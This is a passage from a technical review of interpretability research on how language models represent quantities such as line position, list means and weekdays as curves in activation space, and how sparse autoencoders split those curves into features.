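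Sarfati and colleagues tested intermediate values with linear probes, each trained to recognize one mean. They could estimate the probe for 350 by interpolating between the probes for 300 and 400, without training on any lists with a mean of 350. Probes for distant means were less alike, and a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked progressively worse on pairs farther along the curve, so no single direction represents the mean over the whole range.

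Steering gives a clearer test of what an intermediate point means. Suppose researchers steer a model halfway from a normal distribution with a mean of 300 to one with a mean of 700, each with a standard deviation of 100. An intermediate distribution would be normal, with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. An equal mixture of the original two would also have a mean of 500, but its standard deviation would be √(100² + 200²), or about 224. When Sarfati and colleagues steered along the curve, the model's output stayed close to the intended normal distribution. When they steered in a straight line, the output's mean reached 500 but its spread became much larger. Weekdays have no equivalent of the intermediate distribution, because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday for the model to predict.

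This steering was at the last layer, so the objection to late steering applies here too. Smooth changes there don't show how earlier layers would respond to an intermediate mean, and Gupta and colleagues have not yet extended their sensitivity test to continuous quantities. The evidence that real inputs produce intermediate activations avoids this problem because it involves no steering.

The model also doesn't have to follow the curve when its belief changes. In one experiment, the mean of the list jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. Its activations therefore left the curve for σ = 100 as they moved between the two regions, which the researchers call attractors. The researchers also couldn't predict the activations for other combinations of μ and σ by adding movements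 along the curve for the mean and the curve for the spread.

Wurgaft and colleagues give an example outside language in which the intermediate value is visible. They trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, then moved its activation from the one for one car position to the one for another. When the activation followed the fitted curve, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill. When it followed a straight line, the car became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to its destination.

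### Choosing the wording

These results support different descriptions, even though plots of all of them could show a smooth line through a set of points.

| Representation | Wording the evidence supports | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| Day named in a sentence | Seven states in calendar order around a ring | A circle whose angle gives the time of the week |
| Day given as an answer, in late layers | A loop along which probability passes from each day to the next | A continuous scale of days |
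| Temperature or colour | An ordered shape along which the model's choice of word changes gradually | A separate, usable position for every degree or shade |
| Mean of a list of numbers | A curve whose coordinate is the mean, tested from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100 | A scale for the mean that works the same way at every spread |

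## How does a model keep track of its position in a line of text?

Emails, source code and scanned documents often have a maximum line width, with a newline wherever the next word would go over it. A language model trained on such text learns to predict these newlines. In a study first published online in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Their study is the fullest account so far of how a language model computes with a curve.

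This text has a limit of 30 characters per line:

```
The ferry left the harbour at
noon and reached the island
before dark, because the wind
had eased and the tide was
```

The last line has 26 characters, so four remain. The word "low" fits because it needs four, counting the space before it, but "high" needs five, so a newline should come first. A person can see this at a glance, but a model receives only a sequence of tokens, with nothing to indicate how many characters each one has or where the margin is. It has to find the character count c of the current line and the width w of the earlier lines, then compare the remaining distance r = w − c with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

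Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it with line limits from 15 to 150 characters. At every limit, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line. Many of the experiments use one prompt about a chemical element, with a limit of 50 characters. Its last line stops after 42 characters, and the next word should be "aluminum". With its space and full stop, that word would bring the line to 52 characters, two over the limit. Haiku gives a newline a probability of 0.79.

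### A curve for the character count

The researchers started from a dictionary of ten million features, trained with a variant of the sparse autoencoder called a crosscoder. They averaged each feature's activation at every character count and found ten features that rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. Two of these were active on the last word of the aluminum prompt, one covering counts from about 35 to 55 and the other from 45 to 65. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths give a more precise position than either alone.

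The six-dimensional curve of average activations looks like a helix in the first three principal components and twists in a more complicated way in the other three. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the averages followed almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

To test whether Haiku uses this curve, they removed its subspace from one early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. They then changed the apparent count in the aluminum prompt by replacing the activation a with

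a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation at count c. They did this in three adjacent early layers, on the last two tokens, and kept the two counts consistent with each other. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

### Adding up token lengths

A token's initial vector, or embedding, reflects the token's length. The average embeddings for lengths from 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a circle, with a third component that oscillates. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a count of the characters so far in the line. The heads' outputs affect this count about four times as much as the MLPs' outputs do.

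The model counts the characters in a line using several attention heads, none of which counts the whole line alone. One head in the first layer attends to the previous newline for about four tokens, and its output then favours counts from 5 to 20 characters. Further into the line, it spreads its attention over the last few tokens instead. Once it no longer attends to the newline, at least eight or so tokens must have passed, so its output favours a count of about 40. It also corrects for token length, favouring lower counts if the tokens it attends to are shorter than average and higher counts if they are longer. Other heads do the same but stop attending to the newline earlier or later.

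The output of each first-layer head is close to a straight line in activation space. A head can only take weighted sums of its inputs, so it can't produce much more curvature than they have. The curve appears when the model adds the outputs of several heads that change over at different distances from the newline. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

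### Why the curve ripples

If a model stored the count as the length of a single vector, the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the gap between neighbouring counts. A transformer rescales its activations before most operations, which removes much of that difference in length. The curve is a compromise between using one dimension and using 150. Its points are all at similar distances from the origin, and it bends enough to separate neighbouring counts.

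Gurnee and colleagues show with a simplified example why such a curve has ripples. Suppose that the values lie on a circle and that each should have a vector similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. The table of similarities then has the same form as the earlier table for months, so its eigenvectors are waves. An exact solution needs nearly all of the waves. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the five largest, which are a constant and the sines and cosines that complete one and two cycles per turn. If these five have equal weight, two values at an angle θ from each other have the similarity

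s(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This is 1 at θ = 0, falls through zero at 72° to −0.25 at about 104°, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. The authors call this rebound ringing, and the ripples in the curve's shape are the same effect. Haiku's average activations, probes and features all have this pattern, with negative similarity between counts a moderate distance apart and positive similarity between counts farther apart.

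Ripples also formed in a simulation that had no waves built in. The researchers placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest. In three dimensions, the points settled into a shape like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the curves that Modell and colleagues plotted for colours, dates and years.

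This argument shows that a rippled curve is the best solution for a pattern of similarity that the authors chose, but not that training optimizes for that pattern. However, from layer 0 to layer 3, Haiku's representation of each count becomes more sharply peaked and the ringing grows stronger, as the argument predicts.

The ripples that Karkada and colleagues derive from the statistics of text involve the same trade-off between dimensions and resolution. In their word embeddings, each additional wave lets a linear probe recover the year more precisely. But their derivation concerns words that appear near each other, so it doesn't directly explain how a model represents a character count, which isn't a word and which the model has to compute for itself.

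### Twisting one curve against another

Haiku stores the line width on the newline tokens, along a separate curve. Each newline token has features for the number of characters since the previous newline. To compute how much room is left, the model has to compare this width with the character count on the current token.

Certain attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, make this comparison. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. For curves made of waves, the head can find a chosen difference between two values in this way. Rotating the pair (cos ωc, sin ωc) by the angle ωε gives (cos ω(c + ε), sin ω(c + ε)), so a fixed matrix that rotates every pair by the right amount slides the whole count curve along itself by ε characters.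 If the keys bring the width curve into line with it, the dot product is

Σₖ aₖ cos(ωₖ(c + ε − w))

where the a's are the sizes of the waves. This is highest when w − c = ε, or in other words when ε characters remain. The same head works for any line width. With a count stored as one number, the dot product could only multiply c by w, and the result would keep rising along the line without peaking near the end.

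For most curves, no matrix can slide the curve along itself. Haiku's count curve is close to one that a matrix can slide, since a set of waves explains at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible.

The researchers checked the twist by comparing probes for each count with probes for each line width. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the two sets never exceeded about 0.25, and it was highest where count and width were equal. After the boundary head's query and key matrices transformed the probes, the maximum similarity rose to almost 1, and the peak moved to widths slightly greater than the count. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

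One boundary head can't distinguish every distance from the end of the line, because its output rises and falls. Head 0, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. Several layers of Haiku have sets of about three such heads with different offsets. Head 1's output changes most between 10 and 20 characters from the end, and head 2's between 5 and 15. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum follows a curve in two dimensions on which the distances are evenly spaced. Those two dimensions capture 92% of the variance. Removing them mainly harmed newline prediction, and inserting the average for a different number of remaining characters changed the newline's probability in the aluminum prompt.

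### Does the next word fit?

The model still has to compare the remaining distance r with the length ℓ of the word it is about to write. At about 90% of the network's depth, the average activations for these two quantities trace slightly bent curves in almost perpendicular subspaces, so we can picture r and ℓ as the two axes of a graph. A word fits when ℓ is no greater than r, so the line r = ℓ separates the cases that need a newline from those that don't. A later layer can distinguish them by computing the weighted sum r − ℓ and checking its sign.

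On real text, a flat boundary of this kind had an AUC of 0.91, which means that it ranks a randomly chosen place where a newline comes next above one where it doesn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's guess at the next word rather than its estimate of the space left on the line.

This part of the account is the least complete. Gurnee and colleagues say that the flat boundary can't be the full explanation, because many words consist of several tokens. An ideal system would also shift probability to the newline from every word that is too long, but Haiku doesn't appear to do this. They didn't study how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines or what happens when its count is uncertain.

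### A visual illusion

An account of a mechanism should predict when the mechanism will fail, so the researchers looked for other text in which the counting heads behave unusually. They found the string "@@", which in listings of code changes marks a point where a program might need to restart its count. Some heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to "@@".

They then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads attended to it, and Haiku no longer predicted the newline correctly. The effect also appeared when they asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, whatever order the options were in.

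As a control, they tried 180 other pairs of characters in the same places. Most reduced the newline's probability only moderately and left it as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, such as ">>" and "||", and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. The test supports the role of these heads in measuring a line, but it doesn't test the curve's shape, since heads that counted in some other way could be disrupted too.

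### Ten features or one curve

The model's character count can be described in two ways. In the first, ten features switch on and off as the line gets longer, and their activations together give the position. In the second, a point moves along a curve, and one coordinate gives the position. Gurnee and colleagues regard these as two views of the same object because either one determines the other, apart from a small reconstruction error.

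The feature description leaves the reader more to put together than the curve description does. In terms of features, a boundary head is a table of interactions. For example, it responds when a feature for "35–50 characters so far" on the current token coincides with one for "previous line 40–60 characters long" on the newline. If each quantity had ten features, there would be 100 such pairs for every head. In the curve description, the same head slides one curve along another by a fixed offset. The researchers call the extra burden of the feature description a "complexity tax". They consider the features a true account of the computation, but a needlessly complicated one if the reader doesn't also know how the features are related.

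The geometric description takes a lot of researchers' time, and it is straightforward only when they know which quantity to plot. The researchers first tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching alone and made little progress. They didn't know that the model kept the count and the width separate, or that it stored the width only on newlines, until they looked at the features. Even then, dozens of features seemed related to newlines, and the researchers could tell them apart only after measuring activations against the count in text they had wrapped themselves. For the parts of the task that concern meaning, such as choosing "aluminum", they relied on features alone.

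### The same curve in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, but T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), by Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky, repeated much of the analysis on models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction was a newline at the places where the text had one. This measure doesn't penalize newlines predicted in the wrong places. They also trained linear probes at each layer to predict the character count. For two of the models, the table gives the range for the whole family.

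| Model | Newlines predicted | Best layer for the probe | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

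Model size doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. Pythia-410m predicted more than three times as many newlines as GPT-2-XL, a larger model, and Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training text matters more. A count that a probe can read doesn't guarantee good line breaks either, because a model also has to find the line width and guess the next word. The probe worked slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, although the smaller model predicted far fewer newlines. The probe did poorly on Gemma-3-4B, although that model's family is among the most accurate, perhaps because a linear probe is a poor measure of a count that lies on a curve.

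In the stronger models, the averages form a smooth, ordered path that is mostly confined to three dimensions, compared with six in Haiku. T-Tech's researchers measured the angle of each point in the plane of the first two components. In Llama 3.1 8B, 99.2% of the steps from one count to the next turned in the same direction, compared with 57.7% in GPT-2, where there is hardly a consistent rotation at all. The rotation had a fitted period of about 155 in Llama, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. (The researchers give the unit as tokens, but their positions are numbers of characters.)

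The researchers point out that 155 is close to the line width of 150. The models may adapt the curve to the width, or the match may come from the analysis, since no line was longer than 150 characters and the leading principal components of a smooth curve tend to be waves about as long as the range of input values. Wrapping the same documents at 80 characters would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also report that the path turns clockwise in some models and anticlockwise in others. This difference has no meaning, as with the weekday circle.

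For Llama and Gemma-2-9B, the researchers also projected the averages onto the directions of selected SAE features, and the resulting path nearly overlapped with the original. This supports the idea that the features and the curve are equivalent in models other than Claude, although the features' automatically generated labels often did not reflect their connection with position.

These results are correlations. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) adds interventions on Llama 3.1 8B. It reports a similar helix at layer 5, where three components capture 96.8% of the variance of the averages. Removing those components sharply increased the model's line-breaking error, while removing three random dimensions made no difference.

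They then added a small set of trainable weights and trained the model only to move its layer 5 activations for each count closer to their place on an ideal helix, without using the model's predictions. The average distance from the correct line break fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the newlines reduced it to 4.6.

A tidier helix, however, explains at most part of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied just the helix coordinates from the trained model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9. Copying other low-dimensional parts of the activation, or activations from later layers, recovered much of the gain, so the training must have changed something besides the three dimensions it targeted. The ablation is therefore better evidence than the training result that Llama uses the helix.

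### Brackets, indentation, tables and the size of numbers

Character counting might be a special case, since it is so common in training text. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They studied bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, a token's row and column in a table, and a number's order of magnitude. For each quantity, they averaged the activations for every value and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance.

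| Quantity | Components needed | Best probe score on new data | Highest twist score, Gemma models | Highest twist score, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 53–57% correct | 0.03–0.06 | 0.13 |
| Table column | 1 | 98–99.6% correct | – | – |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 94–95% correct | 0.21–0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 1–4 | 75–82% correct | 0.14–0.22 | 0.24 |
| Size of a number | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 0.21–0.29 | 0.72 |

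The twist score measures how much an attention head's query matrix rearranges the averages. It is 1 minus the correlation between the distances between the averages before the matrix is applied and those after. A head with a high score doesn't necessarily behave like Haiku's boundary heads. The strongest indentation heads in Qwen3-4B mostly kept the indentation levels in order (rank correlations of at least 0.77), but its strongest heads for number size did not keep the sizes in order (0.23 at most).

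Bracket depth and table column only loosely resemble the count in Haiku, though Bassi and Tomar present them as repeating that finding. Haiku's count has one coordinate but takes six dimensions to represent. A quantity with over 90% of its variance in a single component is closer to a straight line, or to something simpler. In Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 has its own direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One outlying value can account for most of the variance even if the others are in no order. By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues saw ringing and the baseball-seam shape for both rows and columns of tables in Haiku.

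The bracket results have another weakness, which the paper acknowledges. The probes scored at least 99% on the examples used to train them but only 53 to 57% on new ones. Guessing would score about 9%, so the probes learned something, but much of it was probably a link between particular bracket characters and particular depths that didn't hold in other text. The averages may reflect the same link.

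Bassi and Tomar also replaced a token's components along the three main directions for each quantity with those from a token that had a different value. Probe scores dropped sharply, whereas doing the same with random directions had almost no effect in most cases. This shows that the information is in those directions, but not that the model uses them, because Bassi and Tomar didn't measure the effect on the model's predictions.

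One hypothesis is that tidy, low-dimensional representations of a quantity appear when a token's identity gives the quantity's value directly, and that models have to construct other representations by combining information across positions. For example, a model has to count to track table columns or bracket depth, because the same separator appears between every pair of columns and a closing bracket can occur at any depth.

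Number size was the only quantity with no orderly curve in any of the three models. The averages had no clear order in the leading components, and none of the 20 SAE features that varied most with size rose or fell steadily with it. Probes could still partly predict the size, at least in some layers, so a readable quantity doesn't have to lie on a recognizable curve. This doesn't contradict the number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models. Bassi and Tomar averaged all numbers with the same power of ten, such as 10 to 99, and over that range positions on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 cancel out.

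## What happens to a curve when a sparse autoencoder splits it into features?

Explainers usually label one SAE feature at a time. In Haiku, ten features each cover one stretch of the character-count curve, so a label can describe a stretch, such as "35 to 55 characters into the line", but not the whole curve. How an SAE divides a curve therefore determines what its labels can describe. In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues described the ways an SAE can divide a curve and tested which occur in practice.

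### Activations as sums of points

Their account starts from the fact that one activation usually carries several quantities. At the end of "On Monday it was 50 degrees", for example, it may hold both a day and a temperature. They write the activation as

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), with i running over a small set S

where S contains the few quantities present in the text, mᵢ is the value of quantity i, and fᵢ gives the matching point on that quantity's shape in activation space. If every shape is a straight ray from the origin, this is the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues call the general version an additive mixture of manifolds. They use it to define their terms and don't claim that real models satisfy it.

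An SAE receives only the sum of the shapes' contributions, so it has to infer both which shapes are present and where the activation lies on each one. Most older methods for finding curves in data assume that each data point lies on a single curve, so they don't apply directly to activations that combine several.

### Three ways to divide a circle

An SAE captures a shape, on their definition, if a small, fixed group of features can rebuild every point on it to within some error ε:

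‖x − Σ zᵢDᵢ‖ ≤ ε, with i running over the group

Here Dᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is its strength. The group can have no more features than the shape has dimensions, so a circle gets two.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent the weekday circle with two features in perpendicular directions. Feature strengths can't be negative, so without a constant offset the two features reach only a quarter of the circle. With an offset of −1 along each direction, strengths of 1 + cos(2πd/7) and 1 + sin(2πd/7) rebuild all seven days, where d is the day number and Monday is 0. Both features are then active on every day.

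If an SAE has more than two features for the circle, the features can specialize in different parts of it. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and distinguish two forms. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the circle, and hardly any are active together. In dilution, many features overlap, several are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole shape. The table gives an invented example of each.

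| Arrangement | Features for the week | Active on Tuesday | Possible label for one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | Both, with strengths 1.62 and 1.78 | "Monday" or "midweek" |
| Shattering | 7, one for each day | 1 | "Tuesday" |
| Dilution | 14, two for each run of three days | 6 | "early in the week" |

Capture is the tidiest arrangement, but it doesn't solve the labelling problem. One of the two captured features is strongest on Monday, followed by Tuesday and Sunday equally. The other is strongest on Wednesday. An explainer given only the top examples for each would probably miss that both features are active all week, and would have no basis for connecting them.

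Bhalla and colleagues also prove that an idealized SAE captures a shape if it reconstructs activations well, contains directions that span the shape, and has no two directions too similar to each other. For a circle, the cosine similarity between any two directions must be below 1/3. Seven directions spaced evenly around a circle have neighbours with a similarity of 0.62, so an SAE that has tiled a circle this way doesn't meet the condition.

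### Why more features can lower the training loss

Many SAEs are trained with a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, which favors tiling. To rebuild a point at 45° on a circle of radius 1, two perpendicular features each need a strength of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A single feature that points at 45° needs a strength of only 1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves more generally that adding another direction can lower the total loss even when the SAE already has enough directions to rebuild a multi-dimensional feature exactly.

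They also show how quickly the number of directions grows if the SAE can use fewer features at once than the shape has dimensions. With one active feature at a time, getting within 0.1 of every point on the circle takes 32 directions, and getting within 0.05 takes 63. The result about the loss applies to SAEs with this penalty but not to TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero.

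Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs only on points from a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 features, each feature became active on its own arc. Adding features kept reducing the loss slightly, and the circle could take up dozens of them before the loss levelled off.

### Eight shapes with known answers

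To find out when capture occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, placed all 48 in a 128-dimensional space, and formed each activation by adding points from four of them. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million of these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 features to be active at once.

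The activations in this experiment were constructed, so each shape's exact contribution was known. For each shape, as many features were selected as the shape had dimensions, and capture was measured by how much of the shape's contribution those features could rebuild. With very few features active at once, unrelated shapes shared features and the SAE shattered them. With many active at once, the features became redundant, which is called dilution. Capture was best with an intermediate number of active features.

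The best number of active features is less clear than this suggests. The capture score peaked with about four active features, but each shape occupies about 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four shapes at once should take around ten features. In an appendix, the features separated most cleanly into one group per shape when about 8 to 16 were active. That range fits the theory better, but it comes from a different measurement.

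### Years and weekdays in Llama

The researchers next trained SAEs on layer 19 activations from Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. They used five designs, with either 32,768 or 65,536 features, and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. The quantities they tested included the colours and temperatures from their steering experiments, as well as ages, years, weekdays, places and the formality of a sentence.

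On average, the SAEs did not capture shapes compactly. As Bhalla and colleagues added features one by one, the reconstruction of a shape improved, but it levelled off only well after the number of features had passed the number of dimensions. Each feature rebuilt a roughly straight piece, and the pieces together approximated the curve. They conclude that current SAEs dilute these shapes across many features. They averaged this result over quantities and SAE designs, so it may hide exceptions.

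They plotted the activation of the top ten features in each SAE against the calendar year. These plots are called tuning curves, a term from neuroscience. Some features were active in particular decades, and in most of the SAEs, others peaked every ten years, tracking the last digit. An explainer could accurately label a feature of the first kind "the 1980s" and one of the second kind "years ending in 7". The peaks of the second feature are spread across a timeline, but they would all fall in a single stretch of a circle with period 10, like the circles that models use for numbers. A reader couldn't infer such a circle from either label.

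The boundaries between features also depend on the SAE. When the researchers sampled points around the weekday ring and coloured each by its most active feature, TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while SAEs trained with the penalty on strengths divided it along straight lines. A description of where one feature stops and the next begins may therefore describe the SAE more than Llama.

### The case for SAEs

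Despite these results, SAEs can preserve curves. If an SAE rebuilds an activation accurately, its features must together contain the activation's position on every shape. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the geometry survives but is badly organized for reading one feature at a time.

Their best evidence comes from comparing different SAEs. Individual directions matched poorly between designs, and so did the features' activations on random text. The activations matched strongly when the researchers compared them only at points on a particular shape. The SAEs had divided the same shape differently but preserved similar positions along it.

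Splitting a curve into many features would help explain several common complaints about SAEs. Training an SAE twice gives different features because a curve can be tiled in many ways. Steering with one feature works badly because it pushes an activation in a straight line off the curve. Labels fail because a feature makes sense only as part of its group.

The defence has limits. Most of the SAEs left more than a tenth of the variance unexplained, and some detail of the shapes may be in that remainder. The defence also helps readers only if they can tell which features belong together.

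### Regrouping features that fire together

Clustering features by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can work when a circle has many features. But features on the same shape can have very different directions. If two features capture a circle, they can be perpendicular, and if seven features split the week into days, the directions for Monday and Thursday have a cosine similarity of −0.90.

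Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at when features are active. They set sᵢ to +1 if feature i is active on a token and −1 if it isn't, then fitted an Ising model, which physicists first used to study magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for every other feature. If features A and B are each often active with C, they will often be active together, even with no other connection between them. The Ising model explains this with the A–C and B–C couplings and leaves the A–B coupling at zero.

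The signs of the couplings between features also indicate how an SAE has divided a shape. The couplings are positive when the features capture the shape, because they are active together, and negative when the features shatter it, because they exclude one another. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings, which makes the group harder to detect. The researchers therefore grouped features by the size of their couplings, ignoring the sign, and then checked that each group's activations lay in only a few dimensions.

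One experiment compared five measures of how strongly features are connected, using the top three features for each of colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three sets clearly, while similarity of direction and ordinary correlation did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, did about as well as the Ising couplings. The test was small, with only nine features.

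The full procedure then recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias from one of the Llama SAEs without labelled examples. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which followed the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call the method "a workaround, not a solution", though they consider it useful for suggesting hypotheses.

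An independent test supports their caution. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, built artificial activations from 64 straight lines and 64 curved shapes. They made one version in which shapes appeared independently and another in which certain shapes tended to appear together, as topics do in real text. The table shows the average R² for recovering each shape's contribution.

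| Method | Independent shapes | Correlated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE features regrouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE features regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Groups learned during training | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping helped a lot when the shapes were independent, but less when they weren't. Partial correlation, which removes indirect connections much as the Ising model does, was less affected by dependence than ValuePCA. No such method can fully solve the problem, because two concepts that often appear together can be directly connected without lying on the same shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram also report trying correlations and Ising-style couplings on SAEs from real vision models "without great success".

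### Can curves use up a dictionary?

Tiling could also affect which other concepts an SAE finds. If every extra feature on a common curve lowers the loss a little, training may favour adding features there over learning a rare concept. Michaud and colleagues modelled this as a problem of allocating N features to minimize

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often concept i occurs, nᵢ is how many features it receives, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains. They assumed that frequency falls as i^−(1+α) from the most common concept to the rarest, and that the loss on a curve falls as n^−β.

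If β is larger than α, giving a curve more features soon stops helping, and the number of concepts the SAE finds grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, that number grows more slowly, as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an SAE ten times as large finds 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation, the most common concept was a curve and all the others were single directions. An SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts because most of the remaining features went to the curve.

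Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real SAEs, because they don't know α or β for a real model. They also found a reason to doubt it. When points varied in distance from the origin as well as in angle, as real weekday activations do, their small SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. The tiling in Llama shows that curves take more features than they need, but not that they take enough to crowd out thousands of other concepts.

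An SAE may use a moderate number of features to represent a curve, judging by months in Mistral 7B. Dalili and Mahdavi took an SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained and selected 77 features that respond to month names. That is far more than are needed to represent a ring, but about 0.1% of the SAE's 65,536 features.

### Features with more than one dimension

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, the block-sparse featurizer, a dictionary whose units are groups of directions. It gives each group g a short list of numbers, z_g, whereas an SAE multiplies each direction by a single number. In two of its three versions, it keeps the k groups with the largest norms ‖z_g‖ and sets the others to zero. The sparsity constraint counts a group once, however many of its directions are used, which removes the incentive to tile the curve with separate features.

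The length of each group's list, treated as a vector, shows how strongly the concept is present, like an ordinary feature's activation. The numbers in the list show where the activation lies on the shape. The axes within a group are arbitrary, as they are for the weekday circle, so the researchers chose new ones by running PCA on the group's output.

On artificial sums of shapes, the three versions of the method recovered each shape with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, has well-known neurons that detect curved lines at particular orientations. Each of these neurons responds to a narrow range of orientations, and so does each SAE feature. A single group, by contrast, stayed active for every orientation, and its output traced a closed loop. Waves that complete one, two and three cycles per turn accounted for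 59%, 18% and 12% of the output's variance.

Fel and colleagues tested only vision models, but Dalili and Mahdavi trained a similar network on language models. In Mistral 7B, the average activations for the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order within one group. Compared with an SAE with the same budget on GPT-2, the groups made it easier to identify members of a concept from a few numbers but rebuilt the activations less accurately.

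Learning groups doesn't guarantee one group per shape, either. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's tests, some shapes were split between two groups covering nearly perpendicular parts, even when the network had exactly as many groups as shapes. A new rule that makes overlapping groups compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. In real vision models, however, they found that most concepts were still spread over several groups.

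*From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few local directions fitted to a language model's activations. Fel and colleagues object that this method assumes each activation comes from one region, whereas an activation that represents both a day and a temperature is a sum of points on two shapes. The method scored 0.38 on their artificial data, and 0.88 when they added the regions' contributions together.

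Bilinear autoencoders use squares. In Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, a feature's activation can be a sum such as

z = (v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)²

where v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular directions of length one. On a circle of radius r in their plane, the two terms are r²cos²θ and r²sin²θ, which always add up to r². One feature can therefore stay equally active around the whole ring. Its activation doesn't reveal the position, but its weights identify the plane, and researchers can project activations onto that plane to see the shape. In an earlier version, Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, found an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year from the weights alone.

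The newer study trained these networks on a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. When the researchers limited how many directions each feature could combine, five dimensions were enough to describe most features. Some shapes had an order that a short label would leave out. For instance, one feature placed uses of the French and Spanish word "de" in names between the English "of" and unrelated uses of "de".

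Individual features matched only 15 to 50% between networks trained with different sparsity penalties, while the space they covered together matched by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing an activation within one of these spaces changes the model's output as expected from the shape.

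## Do place cells, tuning curves and ring attractors describe network features?

Researchers often borrow neuroscience terms to describe SAE features that each cover part of a curve. Bhalla and colleagues plot the features' tuning curves and liken their joint activity to a population code, while Gurnee and colleagues compare Haiku's character-count features to place cells. A tuning curve is only a measurement, but calling something a ring attractor is a much stronger claim about how connected neurons hold their activity in place.

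### Tuning curves and population codes

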